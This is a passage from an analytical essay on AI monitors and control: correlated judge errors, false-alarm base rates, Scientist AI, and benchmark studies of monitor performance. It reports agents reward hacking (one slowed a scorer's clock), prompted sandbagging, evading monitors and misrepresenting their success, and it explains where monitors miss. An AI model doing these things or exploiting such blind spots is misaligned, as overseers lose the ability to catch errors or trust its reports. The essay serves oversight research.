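*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that language models are probabilistic, so using one as a guardrail can make violations less likely but can't guarantee to prevent them, and it favors guardrails that enforce explicit rules. Some systems combine the two approaches. GuardAgent, for example, uses a language model to write the code that performs the check. A person can inspect and test this code before it runs, but it covers only the situations the model accounted for when writing it.

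Rice's theorem limits AI monitors as much as it limits fixed rules, but blacklists have a further weakness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that any finite list omits some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. A monitor that generalises from examples can flag programs missing from the list, but so can a broad fixed rule, such as one that blocks all programs with network access.

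### What requisite variety implies

Some writers appeal to the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in or responses a controller can make. Suppose a machine can develop 12 faults and its operator has 3 possible responses. If each response gives a different result for every fault, even the best operator will get at least 4 different results across the 12 faults. To get the same result every time, the operator would need 12 responses.

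A controller that blocks bad actions needs only two responses, "allow" and "block", however many actions the agent can take. Blocking differs from the responses in this example. If a controller blocks 12 different bad actions, the result each time is that nothing happens. An unbounded action space therefore doesn't mean that only an AI system has enough variety to control the agent.

The controller does need variety in another sense, because it has to tell actions apart. The quarterly report policy, for example, could not distinguish an email full of account balances from one that quoted only public prices. The controller must make every distinction that matters to the company, but it can ignore the many other differences between actions, so a simple rule is sometimes enough.

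Ashby's law also doesn't imply that a monitor with enough variety will judge correctly, since the monitor could make thousands of distinctions and still block the wrong actions. And a company can reduce the variety it has to control by giving its agents fewer tools.

Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, paraphrases the law as requiring a regulator to have at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates. The law is about variety, not speed, so it supports AI monitors less directly than this paraphrase suggests. Late responses do weaken control, as Rohde notes, citing Norbert Wiener, another founder of cybernetics. That is a reason to automate control, but automatic control doesn't have to involve AI.

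### Whether judging is easier than choosing

Judging an agent's action may be easier than finding the right one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Finding a safe way to free up disk space can require a lot of exploration, but anyone who knows the system can quickly tell that a command would delete the customer database. If judging is usually easier, a smaller and cheaper model could supervise a more capable one, and developers could choose a supervisor they have better reasons to trust.

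The advantage disappears when the harm is hard to see. To decide whether a software patch introduces a new weakness, a reviewer may have to understand the program as well as its author does. The monitor's task is also harder than the agent's in one respect, because it has to be right about every action the agent proposes, while the agent needs to find only one that works.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems showing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. The theorems concern the worst case and the text going into a model, so they do not rule out a weaker monitor that catches most bad actions. The paper also questions making the monitor as capable as the agent, because if a trustworthy model of equal ability exists and costs about as much to run, there seems to be little reason to use the untrusted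 one.

Another argument for using AI monitors is that people may be unable to judge some actions themselves, even with unlimited time. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023, when they led a safety team at OpenAI, that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. If they are right, people will eventually need AI to help judge even a single action. But people would also have trouble checking that AI's judgement, so their need for a monitor is not a reason to trust it.

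### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the non-profit LawZero, wants to make the monitor trustworthy by training it differently. Most language models learn to imitate human writing, and then developers reward them for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both stages can give a model goals that nobody specified. A monitor with such goals might bias its verdicts to serve them. Their alternative, called Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

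Two features of the training are supposed to keep the predictor free of goals. First, its training data distinguish facts from claims. "Company X said that its product is safe" is recorded as evidence of what the company said, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. It can forecast that a warning would make a company cancel a product, but it gets no reward if the company does so.

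The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would have Scientist AI filter every action an agent proposed, and block or replace any action above a harm threshold. Bengio and colleagues now define the threshold more precisely. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the predicted probability of a particular harm if the action goes ahead, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the action if

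ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) > α

where α is a limit that people set in advance. An action that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3, because it makes the odds about ten times higher. An action that raises it from 50% to 51% scores only 0.04, although the increase in percentage points is slightly larger. The test is therefore strict about making a rare disaster more likely, and lenient where harm is already likely.

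A single estimate can hide a lot of uncertainty. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that the guardrail use a range and compare its upper end with the threshold. If the threshold were a 5% chance of harm, an estimate of 4% would pass, but a range from 1% to 20% would not. The system could then defer the decision instead of having to choose between acting and abstaining.

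The mathematical case for the predictor's safety is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. In an invented example where *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. This argument is plausible, but the system it describes does not yet fully exist. The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished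 algorithm for it.

The bound also covers only the danger that the predictor has hidden goals, and leaves out mistakes, deliberate misuse and prompt injection, in which someone plants text to mislead a model. An AI monitor would face all three in daily use. The proposal therefore gives much more assurance that the monitor has no hidden goals than that it is accurate. It also needs people to decide which harms count. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that AI systems that only answer questions already presuppose some success in aligning AI with human values.

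In the latest version, Lu and Bengio no longer rely on the predictor alone. If an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Conventional software controls and independent checks supply further evidence before the harness decides. This is more convincing than the claim LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, makes in its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that Scientist AI is "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced systems.

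LawZero's funding depends on the promise of this approach, though as a non-profit it has less of a commercial motive than Holistic AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are giving it 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero will first use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' models and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

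### What happens to the people

Rohde thinks most of this debate leaves out a drawback of delegation. Even if a monitor judges well, people may lose influence over decisions they formally control. Rohde considers a chief executive's authority nominal if the executive sets the company's strategy but an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews.

Human approval does not solve this if people do not understand what they are approving. Rohde gives the example of a 2025 cyber operation in which people chose the targets and approved each escalation, while AI agents did most of the work in between. The people read summaries and accepted recommendations without knowing what the agents were doing. The example is odd because these people were the attackers, and Rohde does not show that the result differed from what they wanted. But a manager could approve a monitor's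 recommendations with just as little understanding.

Rohde, who heads a foundation that advises companies on AI, proposes a form of automated oversight called a "Governance Twin", a separate system that runs alongside an AI system, monitors it for gradual changes in behaviour and gives people a way to intervene. This is close to Kazim's plan, in which people also work at a level above individual decisions. Kazim is satisfied if people set the rules and answer for the outcomes, but Rohde also wants them to understand what the system is doing and be able to redirect it.

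Rohde's concern applies to tiered monitoring. In the example with 1,000 agents, people would see a few hundred of the 60,000 actions each hour, and the monitor would choose which ones. The writer Robin Sloan points out that an AI system reading documents answers the questions people put to it, but people who read the documents themselves also come up with new questions. Reviewers who see only what the monitor selects would miss that benefit. A company could keep some of it by having people read a random sample of the actions the monitor cleared. One reviewer could read 120 an hour, or 0.2% of the total, which is enough to stay familiar with the agents' work but far too few to catch a rare mistake.

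## Objections in principle to AI monitors

Some objections to AI monitors rest on logic and probability, so they don't depend on testing a particular monitor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest one, arguing that nobody can reliably monitor a sufficiently advanced AI system.

### Whether anyone can monitor advanced AI

Several of Yampolskiy's reasons are about human limits. People read and react far more slowly than AI systems work, and they may not understand what those systems are doing. These reasons are much weaker if the monitor is an AI system, because it can read actions about as fast as an agent takes them.

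Yampolskiy's other reasons apply to any monitor. Models can develop abilities that no one predicted, and the only way to learn the outcome of some complex processes is to let them run. A model might also behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. If he is right, no monitor can be certain of foreseeing what an advanced agent will do.

A monitor that checks actions has an easier task, because it judges what the agent has already proposed and can be useful without predicting which abilities the next model will have. It may also detect a new kind of bad behaviour within seconds, where people might take weeks. Fast detection helps only if someone can still undo the damage, which was not possible with the cancelled gym booking.

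An AI monitor does not remove every limit on human oversight, because people may still be unable to check its verdicts. Yampolskiy warns that an AI system used to monitor other AI systems could itself become uncontrollable.

### Who monitors the monitor

An AI monitor may be no more reliable than the agent it watches, since both are usually language models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each model five times on every task. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

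One of their measures is consistency, which scores a model (2*s* − 1)² on a task, where *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its users know what to expect. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and many also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

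These models were working as agents, but a monitor with the same weaknesses might allow an action today and block an identical one tomorrow, or change its verdict because someone had rephrased the policy. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. On the assistant tasks, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, an ability a monitor needs to pass doubtful cases to a person.

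Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken rules, and list its reliability as a limitation of their study. They could have used another model to check the judge, but then someone would have to check that model too. Jason Bloomberg, who advises technology vendors, calls this the "hall of mirrors" problem in SiliconANGLE's *Why agentic AI governance is falling short* (2026).

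In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed a much older version of the problem. The Roman poet Juvenal had asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number is enough. Hurwicz replied that guards can watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so there is no need for a fourth.

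The circle works only if being watched makes a guard truthful. It fails if three guards agree to split the treasure, even though they still watch each other. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Adding supervisors of the same kind would only have added people to pay. The scheme ended when senior judicial officials set up a sting operation, which also helped their careers.

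Hurwicz gives several other ways to end the chain. Some guards, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discourage it in others. Voters can remove an official who fails to supervise. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars that leave a car park by the wrong exit.

Parts of this carry over to AI. A fixed rule can serve as the spikes, for example by limiting the agent to an account that cannot delete anything. People who can replace a monitor are like the voters, provided they find out when it fails. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build something like an intervenor, a monitor with no goals that could corrupt it. Ambition is harder to use because a monitor has no career to protect, although developers can reward correct verdicts during training.

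The larger difference is that Hurwicz worries mainly about dishonest guards, whereas an AI monitor with no reason to help the agent may still fail to recognise a bad action. Better incentives will not fix such mistakes, and a circle of monitors checking one another will reduce them only if the monitors make different mistakes.

### When two monitors miss the same action

Bloomberg's remedy is to use several monitors built on different language models, preferably from different vendors. Each monitor looks for reasons to reject the agent's decision. How much this helps depends on how often the monitors fail on the same decisions.

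Suppose two monitors check every action, and either can block it. Each misses a share *p* of the bad actions. For each bad action, record a 1 for a monitor that misses it and a 0 for one that catches it. Each monitor's results then have an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Let *J* be the share of bad actions that both miss. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is the amount by which *J* exceeds what chance would produce, divided by the variance:

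ρ = (*J* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

*J* = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With a miss rate of 10% for each monitor, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Bad actions that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

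A second monitor therefore helps unless the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.5, however, it removes less than half of the misses, whereas an independent one would remove nine-tenths. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If each monitor flags 5% of acceptable actions, two independent monitors will together flag 9.75% of them. At a correlation of 0.5 they will flag about 7.4%, because they often flag the same acceptable actions.

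The middle rows of the table use measured correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies a set of 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. Kohli converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

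9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number of independent votes above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli's estimate for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes, so people make correlated mistakes too, though fewer of them.

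Some of this correlation may come from the task. People disagree about the sentence pairs, so nine models that share a defensible minority reading all count as wrong. But Kohli found that differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall. The panel also had about two effective votes when choosing the better of two answers, a task on which the models were much more accurate.

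A company could let any one of nine monitors block an action instead of taking a vote. Although their errors were correlated, all nine of Kohli's models were wrong on only 5.1% of items, compared with an average of about 32% for a single model. But at least one model was wrong on 71% of items, which suggests that such a panel would also block a lot of acceptable work. The comparison is rough, because these models chose between three answers, and a monitor mostly chooses between two.

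Larger studies suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

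The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often they are both wrong, so the figure is not a value of ρ. It is still relevant to a monitor that judges an agent's answers. Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers. This judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

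*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports the same bias when judges marked written answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model only 41%.

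Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers do not know why. If that trend has continued, the leading models of late 2026 may share more errors than the ones in these studies. All three studies also used questions with fixed answers, so a correlation of 0.39 may not hold for bad actions by an agent. The joint miss rate depends only on the correlation among bad actions, which a company would have to measure with its own agent and monitors.

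*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the risk of shared errors to what the models have in common, including training data and the later training that shapes their answers. Statistical methods can partly account for this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends discounting agreement between judges that fail in the same way. Otherwise, adding judges can make a system more confident without making it more accurate. Kohli tried two standard ways of combining votes and found that they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Neither was designed for correlated errors, so a better method might do more, but it can't correct a mistake that no judge noticed.

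Adding a check that works differently may be more useful than adding a second AI monitor. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of bad actions and a simple program misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 3%. If the program is replaced with a second AI monitor that also misses 10%, and the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.39, the pair misses 4.5%, even though the second monitor is much more accurate than the program.

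This is one argument for Simon Willison's preference for searching logs of network traffic. An agent may also try to evade an AI monitor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. A program that compares network addresses with an approved list does not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing, but it will miss harm that involves only approved addresses, such as a bad refund.

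### Too many false alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are bad, and a monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. A monitor that never missed a bad action would add only ten real alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes far more difference, because it leaves about 1,090 alarms, including the same 90 real ones. A person could review those in nine hours at 30 seconds each, whereas 50,000 would take over 400 hours.

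Stefan Axelsson made this point in 1999 about intrusion detection, the practice of searching a computer's activity records for signs of a break-in. In his example, a system produces a million records a day, and 20 of them come from break-ins. Even if the detector catches all 20, it can raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real.

Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one are likely to start dismissing alarms. Bloomberg warns of a related problem, automation bias, in which people who have watched a system work many times stop checking it. Either habit could give a human reviewer a higher miss rate than the monitor's.

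A company can reduce the problem by monitoring a group of actions in which bad ones are more common. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a million actions include 8,000 irreversible ones. If all 100 bad actions are among those, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate raises 395 false alarms along with the 90 real ones. But this assumes that the company can reliably identify irreversible actions, and that someone will notice and undo any harm from the rest.

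The base rate is also higher for whole sessions than for single actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions. Over 8,600 sessions, a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 576 alarms for this behaviour, of which 155 would be real. A person could review that many, but a verdict on a finished session comes too late to prevent the behaviour.

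The harness can handle some alarms without a person by blocking the action and letting the agent try something else. False alarms then disrupt the agent's work instead of taking up reviewers' time. If an instruction leads to ten acceptable actions and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of such actions at random, about 40% of instructions will have at least one action wrongly blocked. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, only about 1% will. Base rates are therefore a strong objection to sending every alarm to a person, but a weaker one to automatic blocking by a monitor that rarely raises false alarms. The objection applies equally to fixed rules and human reviewers, which also raise false alarms.

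A monitor's miss rate is also hard to measure when bad actions are rare. In the first example, the monitor clears about 950,000 actions, including ten bad ones. A reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 95,000 cleared actions to expect to find one bad one. Researchers avoid this problem by testing the monitor on bad actions they prepare themselves, though an agent's real ones may be harder to catch.

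### Whether the judge must be an outsider

Even if two monitors are built on different models, the company that builds and profits from the agent may own both. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that this arrangement is not governance. Sawaf compares governance to refereeing and licensing, where the judge's authority must come from outside the party being judged. On this view, if a football team officiates at its own match, the match is unrefereed rather than badly refereed, and drivers who issue their own licences are unlicensed.

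The argument depends heavily on definitions that are open to dispute. Ultimate frisbee players call their own fouls, even in international matches, and the games go ahead. Self-judgement can evidently work when players care about fairness and will meet the same opponents again.

Sawaf's argument from incentives is better. A company may have commercial reasons to overrule its own safety staff, and nobody outside can stop it. Sawaf illustrates this with OpenAI's plan to allow adult content for users who passed an age check, which the company reportedly pursued after its safety staff warned about it. The account comes from a single news report, and Sawaf does not offer it as evidence.

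Companies have kept oversight in-house partly because outsiders cannot see enough. An authority that reads only an AI system's published outputs usually learns of harm after it has happened. Sawaf points out that financial auditors and bank supervisors have long had inside access to the firms they check, and proposes something similar for AI. A separate layer, outside the provider's control, would connect to the AI system while it runs and judge its behaviour. Outside authorities could see what the system does and inspect the layer's decisions.

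An outside judge would have less reason to ignore a problem, but it could still share the agent's blind spots if it used the same language model. Someone would also have to check the outside judge, which brings back the regress. Sawaf answers that the judge's decisions would be open to inspection, so the last check would come from people outside the system, as with Hurwicz's voters.

Sawaf also requires a governance framework to handle every threat at once, from a harmful answer to a single user up to an AI system acting without anyone's permission, and counts partial coverage as failure. This standard is too strict for choosing between imperfect controls, since a monitor that stopped nine-tenths of serious harm would still fail. Separating the agent from its monitor may be easiest for companies that use agents but don't build them, because they can buy the two from different suppliers.

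### What people still have to supply

An outside monitor also needs the right information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that an agent's records alone may not show whether it kept to its goal. If two runs leave identical records but the agent kept to its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only those records must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records will not help, even if their errors are independent.

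A made-up reference in a research paper shows how this can happen. It can have a plausible title, authors, journal and year, so readers have to search the literature to find out whether the cited work exists. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that did not exist. They use "anchor" for any point where outside information or judgement enters a system.

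So far this shows only that a monitor sometimes needs outside information, and a program can get some of that itself, for example by searching a library catalogue. Li and colleagues favour automating routine checks once people have validated them. Their claim that human judgement cannot be eliminated is about deciding what the agent's goal should be and when to change it. An agent's records cannot show whether a company ought to value speed over caution. An AI system could propose an answer, but for Li and colleagues the answer's authority would still come from the people who adopted it.

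This conclusion is reasonable, though it follows largely from the starting assumption that the AI system serves human purposes. Li and colleagues also draw on Alan Turing's work. A consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can add that consistency as a new rule and repeat the process, but no mechanical test can always tell which ways of continuing are valid. Li and colleagues infer that a monitor, which also follows rules, will sometimes need outside help. Nobody has shown that people always choose correctly in such cases, so Turing's work gives little support to the idea that the help has to be human.

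A company still has to decide how often to bring in outside information. Li and colleagues start from the probability *r* that a step is correct if all the earlier ones were. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is then at least *r<sup>L</sup>*. To keep that chance above a target *t*, the checks can be at most this many steps apart, rounded down:

*L* = ln *t* / ln *r*

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct and the target is at least a 50% chance that every step since the last check is correct, the agent can take at most 13 steps between checks. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check has a 99% chance of correcting whatever has gone wrong, the probability that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

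In the same model, a single check at the end does better, with at most a 1% chance of failure, because only one check can fail. But the model assumes that correcting 100 steps of accumulated mistakes is as easy as correcting 13, which is unlikely for most work. A final check also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, so Li and colleagues advise placing checks before them.

The people who make these judgements need practice as well as information. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases and fewer chances to practise on ordinary ones. If a company's monitor handled all the routine cases, its staff would have to judge the hard ones with little practice.

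## What controlled tests of AI monitors have found

In a controlled test, researchers give a monitor records of agents' work that they already know to be acceptable or not, and count its misses and false alarms. The hard part is finding realistic examples of bad behaviour that people have labelled correctly.

### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had started using AI monitors to check whether agents were spoiling its evaluations, but it had no labelled examples to test the monitors on. It built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) of 10,919 agent runs on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs. They judged 1,014 harmless and found behaviour that METR wanted to detect in the other 1,676. METR tested its monitors only on reviewed runs.

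In 103 runs, agents cheated without being told to, which researchers call reward hacking. One agent, asked to make a training script run faster, skipped the training and handed in a link to the original model. METR found these runs mostly by looking for odd scores and searching for words such as "hack".

METR also wanted examples of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. It found no severe natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed that the sandbagging was prompted. METR therefore had another Claude model edit the text, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

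The monitors were ordinary language models with a simple prompt. Each read a run in pieces, always with the first five messages for context, and gave it a score from 0 to 10. METR set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate, because its staff could check about that many alarms. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the underperformance. The monitors read each run after it had ended, so METR did not test whether they could stop an action in time.

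METR also gives a more flattering measure, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad run higher than a random harmless one. The best monitors reached 96% for cheating and 91% for underperformance, yet at a workable threshold these same monitors missed 13% of the cheating and 22% of the underperformance. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few examples of cheating. For a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini, the plausible range ran from 79% to 89%.

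Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, the agent was supposed to speed up a program but instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of a thousand, and a comment in its code described the trick. The o4-mini monitor gave this run a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Monitors are also hard to adjust because nearly every score is 0 or 10, so moving the threshold changes little.

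METR expected better prompts and more capable models to reduce the misses. Hall and Thompson tested more capable models a year later, giving METR's prompt to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as two of the original monitors. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best now caught nearly all the cheating but still only about 80% of the underperformance, possibly because an agent hiding its ability can look just like a weaker agent. METR thinks catching this may require comparing the agent's results across many tasks, and that nobody should rely on reading single runs to catch it.

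Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have gotten the models to review them, but they kept METR's wording so that the two studies would be comparable. A company using such a monitor would have to decide whether the harness should allow or block an action when the monitor gives no verdict. Allowing it would make every refusal on a bad action a miss, and blocking it may keep the agent from doing its job.

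### Counting bad runs and catching them

Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, made up of risky actions that agents took for users outside benchmark tests. They conclude that AI monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. They do not consider the models they could test a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because catching more real problems also means sorting through more false alarms.

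The difference arises because known error rates can correct a total but not a single verdict. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, flags 5% of acceptable ones, and flags 800 runs out of 10,000. If every run were acceptable, it would have flagged about 500. The estimated share of bad runs is therefore

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

or about 400 runs. Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test makes mistakes. The company learns how many runs were bad without learning which ones. To find those, someone has to go through 800 alarms, of which about 320 are real, and another 80 bad runs are not among them.

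The estimate depends on knowing the monitor's error rates accurately. If its false alarm rate on these agents were 6% instead of 5%, the same 800 flags would imply about 270 bad runs, and at 4% they would imply about 530. Rare behaviour is much harder to measure, because ten bad runs in 10,000 would add fewer than eight flags, while an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would change the count by about 100. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can therefore track cheating that happens in several percent of runs, but is nearly useless for counting something that happens in one run in a thousand.

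### Strict and lenient monitors

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared 22 models as monitors, 12 of them proprietary and 10 open-source. Their test has 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one misbehaves, so a monitor cannot do well just by flagging alarming topics. The pairs fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 responses) include helping with a harmful request and writing insecure code. The evidence is usually plain in the response.
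- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 responses) covers models that give in to a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer once they added it.
- **Specification gaming** (876 responses) covers models that exploit a loophole to appear successful. Two experts both had to agree that a response did this.

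Miss rates varied widely and were higher for the open-source models. Monitors with lower miss rates mostly had higher false alarm rates, which suggests that some monitors are stricter than others without being much better at telling good responses from bad ones. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad responses, a monitor that misses 10% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 30% of the good ones is right as often as one that misses 30% and wrongly flags 10%. A company that chooses a monitor by its miss rate alone may just be choosing the strictest one.

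Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 labelled examples to test whether learning to detect easily produced misbehaviour would help it detect less obvious kinds. It improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and the gains did not reliably carry over to new strategies. This counts against the argument that AI monitors can handle cases nobody foresaw, though a larger model might generalise better from the same examples.

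### Missing what is in plain sight

Schneider showed that one run is not always enough to tell whether a message reveals secret information. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how much this limitation affects AI monitors and found that they also miss leaks they could have caught.

In Xu's test, a user asks an assistant for personal data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant answers, sometimes with another customer's data. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean answers they approve, so guessing scores 50%.

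If the other customer's address looks like any other address, the exchange contains no sign of the leak, and no monitor can beat 50% by reading it. A leak is easy to spot if the value is of the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+", which is a blood type. Xu controls how many leaks are of this visible kind. The best possible balanced accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and clean answers look. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never do. In this test it equals the share of leaks that are visible, so if 40% of them are, a perfect monitor scores 70%.

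When every leak was visible, a 20-line program that checked values against a list for each field scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. The more capable models were not clearly better, but with nine models Xu could have detected only a strong relationship between capability and score. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

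When Xu gave the monitors a more specific instruction, to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. They had been able to recognise most of these leaks but had not checked for them.

This result supports writing detailed policies for AI monitors, but it also weakens the case for using the monitors at all. Someone who knows to ask for this check could write the 20-line program instead, which is more accurate and gives the same answer every time. AI monitors were supposed to be useful because they could apply a broad instruction to problems nobody had named, but these models did little better than guessing at that task.

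For leaks that a single exchange cannot reveal, a monitor needs more information. Xu tried several combinations, with between six and nine models in each:

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| The user's true stored value, but no rule for comparing | 68.2% |
| A real second run, with another customer's data changed, and a rule | 90.0% |
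| The user's true stored value and a rule | 100% |

The monitors that predicted the result of a second run, instead of observing one, were correct only 1.2% of the time. A company could provide a real second run, but language models word their answers differently each time, so the monitor has to distinguish signs of a leak from ordinary changes in wording. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses.

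### Whether the agent's reasoning helps the monitor

Many monitors read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. There is some support for Korman's view that the reasoning is usually the clearest sign of trouble. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitors caught far more when they read a model's reasoning than when they read only its outputs. METR's monitors caught less underperformance when METR hid the reasoning from them. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to how much cheating they caught, although METR had few cheating runs with visible reasoning to compare.

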